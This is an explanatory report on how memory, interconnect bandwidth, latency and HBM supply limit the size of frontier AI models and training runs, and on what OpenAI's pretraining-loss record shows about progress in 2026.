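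Two-die chips could also halve Kyber's cap, to about 221 trillion parameters. But Wccftech reports a rumour that NVIDIA will mount the smaller chips in pairs, which might preserve the original memory per rack. Continuing the same training estimates to 2029 gives a best size of about 650 trillion parameters, too large for either version of Kyber. The original plan relied on a later system to serve models of that size, which Patel and colleagues describe as eight Kyber racks joined by optical links, with 1,152 GPUs of the next generation, Feynman.

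These dates apply only to companies that depend on NVIDIA. Google connects up to 9,216 of its Ironwood TPUs, each with 192 GB of HBM, in one pod with a single fast network, so a pod can already hold far larger models. Anthropic also uses TPUs. If very large models prove much better, a delay to Kyber would give companies with access to Google's chips an advantage.

### Why frontier models shrank after GPT-4

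The bound suggests that memory should have limited model sizes most strongly in 2024, and leading models do seem to have become smaller then. The original GPT-4 was rumoured to have 1.8 trillion parameters. In *Frontier language models have become much smaller* (2024), Epoch AI estimated that GPT-4o had about 200 billion and Claude 3.5 Sonnet about 400 billion.

This is weak support for the bound, because Epoch AI inferred the sizes largely from how fast the models generated text and how much they cost, so the estimates already assume a link between size and serving speed. The estimates are also well below the 2024 cap of 1.1 to 1.3 trillion parameters. Storing weights in 8 bits, which was more common at the time, would halve the cap, but GPT-4o would still have been less than half of it. Memory therefore doesn't explain why models shrank so far, though it may explain why they didn't grow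 much beyond GPT-4.

The cost of serving many users is a better explanation. In *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal* (2023), Sardana, Portes and colleagues added inference to the usual calculation of the best model size. For a dense model with N parameters, the total number of FLOPs is

6N × training tokens + 2N × inference tokens

A smaller model can match a larger one's quality if it trains on more text. The extra training takes more computation, but every later request takes less. For example, suppose a developer wants the quality of a 13-billion-parameter model and expects it to process 2 trillion tokens over its lifetime. Training a 7-billion-parameter model on 2.1 times as much text achieves the same quality with 17 percent less total computation.

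Sardana and colleagues trained 47 models to check the formula and found that quality kept improving as training data increased, up to 10,000 tokens per parameter. The largest models were far smaller than GPT-4. The formula counts only FLOPs, although the paper includes a version based on actual costs. Decoding leaves the arithmetic units underused, so counting FLOPs alone tends to understate the case for smaller models.

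For a mixture-of-experts model, the FLOP calculation applies mainly to active parameters. Heavy use is therefore a stronger reason to limit active parameters than total parameters, which can grow with little extra compute until they reach the serving cap. If GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet really had so few total parameters, causes other than heavy use probably contributed.

Developers also learned to get more from smaller models. In 2022 DeepMind's Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters, outperformed the 280-billion-parameter Gopher using the same training compute, because it trained on more text. Developers improved their training data and used distillation, in which a small model learns from a larger one's outputs. A shortage of GPUs would also have favored smaller models, because a company with more demand than it can serve gains from a smaller model even if the larger one fits in memory.

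In February 2025, OpenAI released a much larger model anyway, GPT-4.5, which it described as its largest so far. It charged $75 per million input tokens and $150 per million output tokens, compared with $2.50 and $10 for GPT-4o. OpenAI said at the launch that it might not keep such a compute-intensive model in its API, the service for outside developers. In April it announced that it would remove GPT-4.5 from the API in July, because the new GPT-4.1 performed similarly or better on many tasks at much lower cost.

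OpenAI has not disclosed GPT-4.5's size. If it was close to the best size in the 2025 row, 7.3 trillion parameters, serving it in 4 bits would have taken about 12 H100 servers in a pipeline. Even with three tokens per pass, each user would have received only about 20 tokens per second. Five servers with eight B200 GPUs each could have delivered about 43 tokens per second. Two GB200 racks could have served the model easily, but OpenAI released it before those racks were widely available.

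GPT-4.5's high price and early withdrawal from the API fit this account, but competition from cheaper models could also explain them. OpenAI's reasoning models already did better on many mathematics and programming tasks, and GPT-4.1 cost only $2 per million input tokens and $8 per million output tokens. OpenAI also did not return GPT-4.5 to the API after getting more GB200 racks, which suggests that slow memory was not the only reason for withdrawing it.

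## What could slow larger training runs

Companies usually want to finish a training run within a few months, so a run with ten times as much computation needs many more chips. Adding chips shortens the run at first, but each chip's share of the work shrinks, and the chip spends more of its time waiting for data. Eventually, adding more chips does not shorten the run at all.

A chip that multiplies two n×n matrices does n³ multiply-adds and moves 3n² numbers, counting the result. Splitting the same work among eight times as many chips halves n, so each chip does an eighth of the arithmetic but moves a quarter of the data, which is twice as much data per multiply-add. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph (2024), in *Data movement limits to frontier model training*, calculate that an H100 using 8-bit numbers needs n to be about 900 to keep its arithmetic units busy.

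Some steps also have to happen in order. Each layer needs the output of the layer before it, and each update of the weights starts from the result of the previous update. A larger batch gets more work done per update, but only up to a point. The gradient from one batch is an estimate of the gradient over all the training text, and once that estimate is accurate, more examples hardly improve it. In the formula that Erdil and Schneider-Joseph use, one update with a batch of b tokens lowers the loss by

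ΔL = ΔL_max / (1 + b_noise/b)

where ΔL_max is the improvement from an infinitely large batch. When b equals b_noise, called the critical batch size, an update achieves half of that improvement. Quadrupling the batch from there takes four times as much computation and makes each update only 1.6 times as useful.

### The largest efficient run

Erdil and Schneider-Joseph used these facts to estimate how large a three-month training run could be. They modeled the Transformer as a stack of 100 feed-forward blocks, because multiplications by weights make up most of the arithmetic. They assumed 20 training tokens per parameter and a batch of 4 million tokens. They also assumed that the chips could combine every kind of parallelism, that experts received equal numbers of tokens, and that data transfers overlapped perfectly with arithmetic. Because these last three conditions are idealized, real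 runs should hit the limits sooner.

The calculation treats a server of eight GPUs as one large chip and finds the smallest share of a multiplication it can handle without waiting for data. The links between servers determine the smallest block of weights, d'×d', and memory bandwidth determines the smallest number of tokens, b'. For eight H100s, the block is about 26,400 numbers wide and the server needs 591 tokens at a time. The model and the batch can be cut into only so many pieces of that size, which limits the number of servers that can work efficiently.

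A larger model can use more servers. But the number of servers grows in proportion to the number of parameters, while the computation grows with its square, because a larger model also needs more text. At some size the run no longer fits into three months. The largest efficient run, in FLOPs, is

T = (1/(480E)) × (bCt / (Ld'²b'))²

where C is the server's speed in multiply-adds per second, t is the training time in seconds, and one parameter in E is active for each token. For dense models, E is 1.

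| Server of eight GPUs | 16-bit speed (TFLOP/s) | Network, one direction (GB/s) | Largest efficient run (FLOPs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| V100 | 1,000 | 50 | 1 × 10²⁷ |
| A100 | 2,500 | 200 | 3 × 10²⁸ |
| H100 | 7,900 | 400 | 2 × 10²⁸ |

The H100 server has a slightly lower limit than the A100 server because its arithmetic speed grew more than its network bandwidth. A run at the H100 limit would use about 2.4 million GPUs to train a dense model with 12 trillion parameters on 250 trillion tokens. It would have to update the weights eight times a second.

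Beyond this limit, adding chips still speeds up training, but by less. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph expect the share of peak speed that chips reach to fall roughly in inverse proportion to the cube root or fourth root of their number, so doubling the chips would make a run 1.6 to 1.7 times as fast.

Latency, the delay before a transfer or calculation produces anything, sets a harder limit. On an A100, even a tiny matrix multiplication took about 4.5 microseconds, and sending data across the network adds a few more. If these delays total 9 microseconds, they begin to reduce efficiency in runs of about 3 × 10³⁰ FLOPs. They are negligible for current models, whose matrix multiplications typically take 1 to 10 milliseconds.

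One forward and backward pass through 100 blocks takes at least 3.6 milliseconds, however many chips are used, because it contains 400 multiplications that must run in sequence. Three months allow about 2.2 billion such passes, which would process 8.6 × 10¹⁵ tokens. At 20 tokens per parameter, that is enough to train a model with 430 trillion parameters, using about 2 × 10³¹ FLOPs. The paper puts the absolute limit at around 10³¹ FLOPs.

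### What would move the limits

The formulas show how sensitive both limits are to the hardware and the model's design. Each row of the table changes one factor and keeps the rest fixed.

| Change | Bandwidth limit | Latency limit |
|---|---|---|
| Batch twice as large | ×4 | ×4 |
| Half as many layers | ×4 | ×4 |
| Links between servers twice as fast | ×16 | none |
| Memory bandwidth twice as high | ×4 | none |
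| Arithmetic twice as fast | ÷16 | none |
| Delays half as long | none | ×4 |
| Twice as many training tokens per parameter | ÷2 | ÷2 |
| One parameter in eight active | ÷8 | ÷8 |

Faster arithmetic lowers the bandwidth limit because each server then needs larger pieces of work to stay busy. More of the added speed is wasted, although the run doesn't become slower.

Faster links help most until latency becomes the limit. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph consider a tenfold cut in delays a generous upper bound for technology like today's. Such a cut would raise the latency limit 100-fold, and raising it further would require larger batches or shallower models.

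It is unclear how far designers can change batch size or depth. The paper assumes that the critical batch size grows with the sixth root of training compute, so a run with 100 times the compute could use a batch only about twice as large. Earlier research at DeepSeek found growth close to the cube root, which would allow a batch nearly five times as large, although many of the models in that study trained on more text than is usual for their size. The paper's rule implies 1.9 times as many layers for 100 times the compute, while Fahim and Karim's fit gives 1.7 times, so choosing depth to improve quality would leave little extra room for larger runs.

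### How far away the limits are

The largest training run of 2026 takes about 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOPs, according to the estimates behind the forecasts of model size. In Erdil and Schneider-Joseph's fuller simulation, efficiency starts to fall at about 10²⁸ FLOPs, nearly eight times as much. Runs were growing 4.2-fold a year when they wrote, and at that rate the largest would reach 10²⁸ FLOPs in early 2028.

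By then companies will be using different hardware. *Vera Rubin* (Chu, Patel and Nishball, 2026) describes two 800-gigabit network cards for each Rubin GPU, which together carry 200 GB/s, four times as much as an H100's card. Fast links also connect 72 GPUs in each Rubin rack, rather than eight. If the whole rack counts as one large chip, the formula gives a bandwidth limit of about 5 × 10³¹ FLOPs in 16-bit arithmetic. This estimate leaves out traffic inside the rack, but it is so far above the latency limit of 3 × 10³⁰ FLOPs that latency would probably limit training first.

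Two other corrections to the limits roughly cancel out. Leading models now leave most of their weights idle for each token, and using one parameter in eight lowers the limits by a factor of eight. But batches are larger than the paper assumed. Llama 3 405B, with 126 layers, trained on batches of nearly 17 million tokens, which raises the limits 11-fold. The run forecast for 2028, at 2 × 10²⁸ FLOPs, would still be about 200 times below the latency limit. Data movement is therefore a strong reason to buy racks with fast links, but it is unlikely to stop training runs from growing this decade.

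### Making enough memory

Buying that many chips could be harder than connecting them, because each one needs several stacks of HBM. Without the bandwidth that HBM provides, the chips would be idle much of the time. A large training cluster has far more memory capacity than it needs. The 2.4 million H100s in the example have 194 PB of memory, while one copy of the model, with its gradients and optimizer state, takes 0.2 PB.

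HBM is made from DRAM, the standard working memory of computers. Manufacturers make memory dies on silicon wafers, etch tiny holes through the dies and fill the holes with metal to form vertical connections. They grind the dies thin and stack 8, 12 or 16 of them on a base die. Another company usually mounts the finished stacks next to the processor. The connections take up space on each die, and a single bad die or joint can ruin a stack, so a wafer produces much less HBM than ordinary DRAM. In 2024 the American manufacturer Micron said its HBM at the time took about three times as much wafer capacity per bit as ordinary DRAM.

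Three companies, Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron, make almost all advanced memory, and they have been shifting capacity from memory for computers to memory for AI. *A basic memory chip for everyday laptops hit $27.50 in October* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the chip's price had set a record for 19 months in a row. TechRadar's *Memory price skyrockets* cites figures from the research firm Counterpoint for the third quarter of 2026. DRAM revenue was nearly $200 billion, up 369 percent in a year, but shipments rose only about 4 percent, so the average price must have risen about 4.5-fold. Because shipments grew so little, the companies probably made much of the extra HBM by making less of other memory.

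DRAM prices are still rising. According to TrendForce's *Samsung Reportedly Raises 4Q DRAM Prices by Around 20% QoQ* (2026), this is Samsung's fourth quarterly increase in a row, and prices for HBM and server memory are rising most. AI companies also pay more for ordinary DRAM. The 36 CPUs in a Rubin rack have between 37 and 55 TB of low-power DRAM, about twice as much as the rack's HBM, according to Chu and colleagues. Designs such as Engram, which keep part of a model in the CPU's memory, save less money when that memory is expensive.

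Patel and Singh cite the International Energy Agency's estimate that the HBM shortage, which began in 2025, will continue until at least the end of 2027. SK Hynix expects demand to exceed supply through 2030, but the company benefits when customers expect scarcity. It had just reported record quarterly revenue of $78.3 billion, according to Ganglani (2026), in *The memory shortage will last until 2030, SK Hynix says*. Its long-term agreements are better evidence than its forecast because customers have committed money to them. Evertiq's *SK hynix expects memory shortage to last through 2030* (2026) reports that these agreements already cover more than half of the company's capacity for 2027 and 2028.

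Such prices would normally lead manufacturers to build more factories. But a new factory takes years to complete, and demand may have fallen by then. In *Beyond the Memory Cycle*, an analysis for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, Howell (2026) warns of both the present shortage and the risk of overcapacity later. Long-term agreements move some of this risk from manufacturers to their customers.

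Chinese companies also face export controls. In December 2024 the United States restricted exports to China of every type of HBM then in production. This rule applied to stacks sold separately, which Chinese chip designers would need for their own processors. Other rules cover finished processors with HBM attached. Export controls had already influenced how DeepSeek trained its models, because the H800's slower links led it to avoid tensor parallelism.

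### Chips that changed with the memory market

Rubin CPX shows how memory prices can affect a chip's design. NVIDIA planned it as a cheaper processor for prefill, which needs a lot of arithmetic but cannot use all of HBM's bandwidth. The original design used GDDR7, the memory in gaming cards, which costs less per gigabyte and doesn't need HBM's complex packaging.

Chu and colleagues report that NVIDIA then began exploring versions with HBM. They attribute much of the shift to prices. Ordinary DRAM had become much more expensive, while long-term contracts kept HBM prices steadier, so GDDR7 lost much of its cost advantage. If they are right, the shortage pushed NVIDIA towards using more HBM, the memory that takes the most factory capacity.

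Manufacturing difficulties also affected the main Rubin chip. NVIDIA first announced 13 TB/s of memory bandwidth, then raised the target to 22 TB/s to catch up with its competitor AMD. The higher target required HBM to run well above the industry-standard speed. In February 2026, Chu and colleagues wrote that suppliers were struggling to reach that speed and expected the first chips to have closer to 20 TB/s. NVIDIA now lists 19.2 TB/s. The chip's memory capacity did not grow, and NVIDIA is adding a separate storage network for KV caches that no longer fit in HBM.

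### Better models without larger ones

Even if training runs stopped growing, models could still improve. In November 2026, OpenAI published *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), a record of its progress in pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. The record gives the pretraining loss of 13 models since GPT-3.5, measured on a fixed sample of OpenAI's own code that was kept out of training.

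The measure is the average negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to each correct token in the sample (Raschka, *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, 2026). The scores were about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). A model with a score of about 0.76 began producing groundbreaking results in mathematics. Going from 0.91 to 0.76 is like narrowing the choice for each token from 2.5 equally likely options to 2.1.

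*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), an analysis for the research organisation METR, fitted two straight lines to these scores. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast.

More computation alone would not produce this pattern. Kaplan and colleagues found in 2020 that loss is proportional to training compute raised to the power −0.05. By that rule, 4.2-fold annual growth in compute should lower a loss of 0.9 by about 0.06 a year. OpenAI's models improved at about a third of the predicted rate until early 2026 and at 2.5 times the predicted rate afterwards, averaging about 0.05 a year over the four years. The comparison is rough because the rule comes from other text and much smaller models, but it suggests that the models were partly catching up in 2026.

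gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, makes a similar argument from other evidence. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, and the company's president, Greg Brockman, described the model it finished around March 2026 as the result of two years of research. By this account, OpenAI solved its pretraining problems, applied the research it had accumulated and then used computing power that it already had. The post presents this as the explanation to beat, without claiming that it is certainly true.

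The measurements have weaknesses too. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) points out that OpenAI changed how it divides text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which could distort the comparison if the company did not correct for it. The sample of code was also small, but these problems mostly affect the exact slope. The 2024 change in how text is divided would not explain a break in 2026, and the improvement since then is large.

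### What falling loss says about hardware

The acceleration shows that hardware did not prevent rapid progress in 2026, but hardware may still have mattered. OpenAI's chart plots loss against date. Raschka would like to see it with training FLOPs on the horizontal axis, which would help separate the effect of more computation from that of better data and methods. On the current chart, the break in early 2026 could also reflect the spread of 72-GPU racks, which allowed companies to serve much larger models.

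GPT-4.5 offers some support for the hardware explanation. Don't Worry About the Vase notes that pretraining loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, but that GPT-4.5 scored about the same as the later GPT-5.5. OpenAI could therefore train a much better base model by early 2025, before the new racks were common, but it withdrew the model from its API within months. Slow and expensive serving may have delayed the use of better pretraining more than any limit on training did. This evidence comes from only one model, though, and OpenAI has not disclosed its size.

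Pretraining loss also leaves out much of what makes a model useful. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, compares GPT-4o with o3, a reasoning model. Their pretraining losses were about the same, but they scored 127 and 149 on a capability index. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning, a later stage in which the model practises tasks and learns from the results. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published a similar curve for Anthropic's models and notes that pretraining loss does not depend on this stage. A hardware shortage could therefore slow one kind of training while progress continued in the other. However, reinforcement learning also needs chips, and memory bandwidth limits how fast the model can generate practice answers.

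Better data can also replace some computation. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models with public datasets and designs from each year between 2019 and 2025, and compared them on ten fairly easy tests. Newer data improved results as much as a 12.0-fold increase in compute would have, and newer model designs and training settings as much as a 3.7-fold increase. The largest runs used only 10¹⁹ FLOPs, and better data may help large models less because they have more capacity to absorb text of mixed quality.

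Measurements at that scale also miss much of the value of better designs. Patel and Han argue that methods such as FlashAttention and mixtures of experts mainly helped by removing shortages of memory and bandwidth, which made larger amounts of computation usable. A model trained with 10¹⁹ FLOPs seldom runs into those shortages, so the 3.7-fold gain leaves out most of this benefit.

Hardware limits can also slow the discovery of better methods. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, considers methods that help little or not at all in small training runs but a lot in large ones. If many important methods are like this, researchers need larger runs to find or use them. Davidson thinks the effect is probably small, given how often AI companies seem to measure their progress, but asks them to publish the data that would settle the question.

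In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson estimates that AI labour has already made research progress about twice as fast without running into a shortage of chips for experiments. This is evidence against the strongest claims that a lack of computing power holds back research, but a shortage could still appear as AI systems propose more experiments than the available chips can run.
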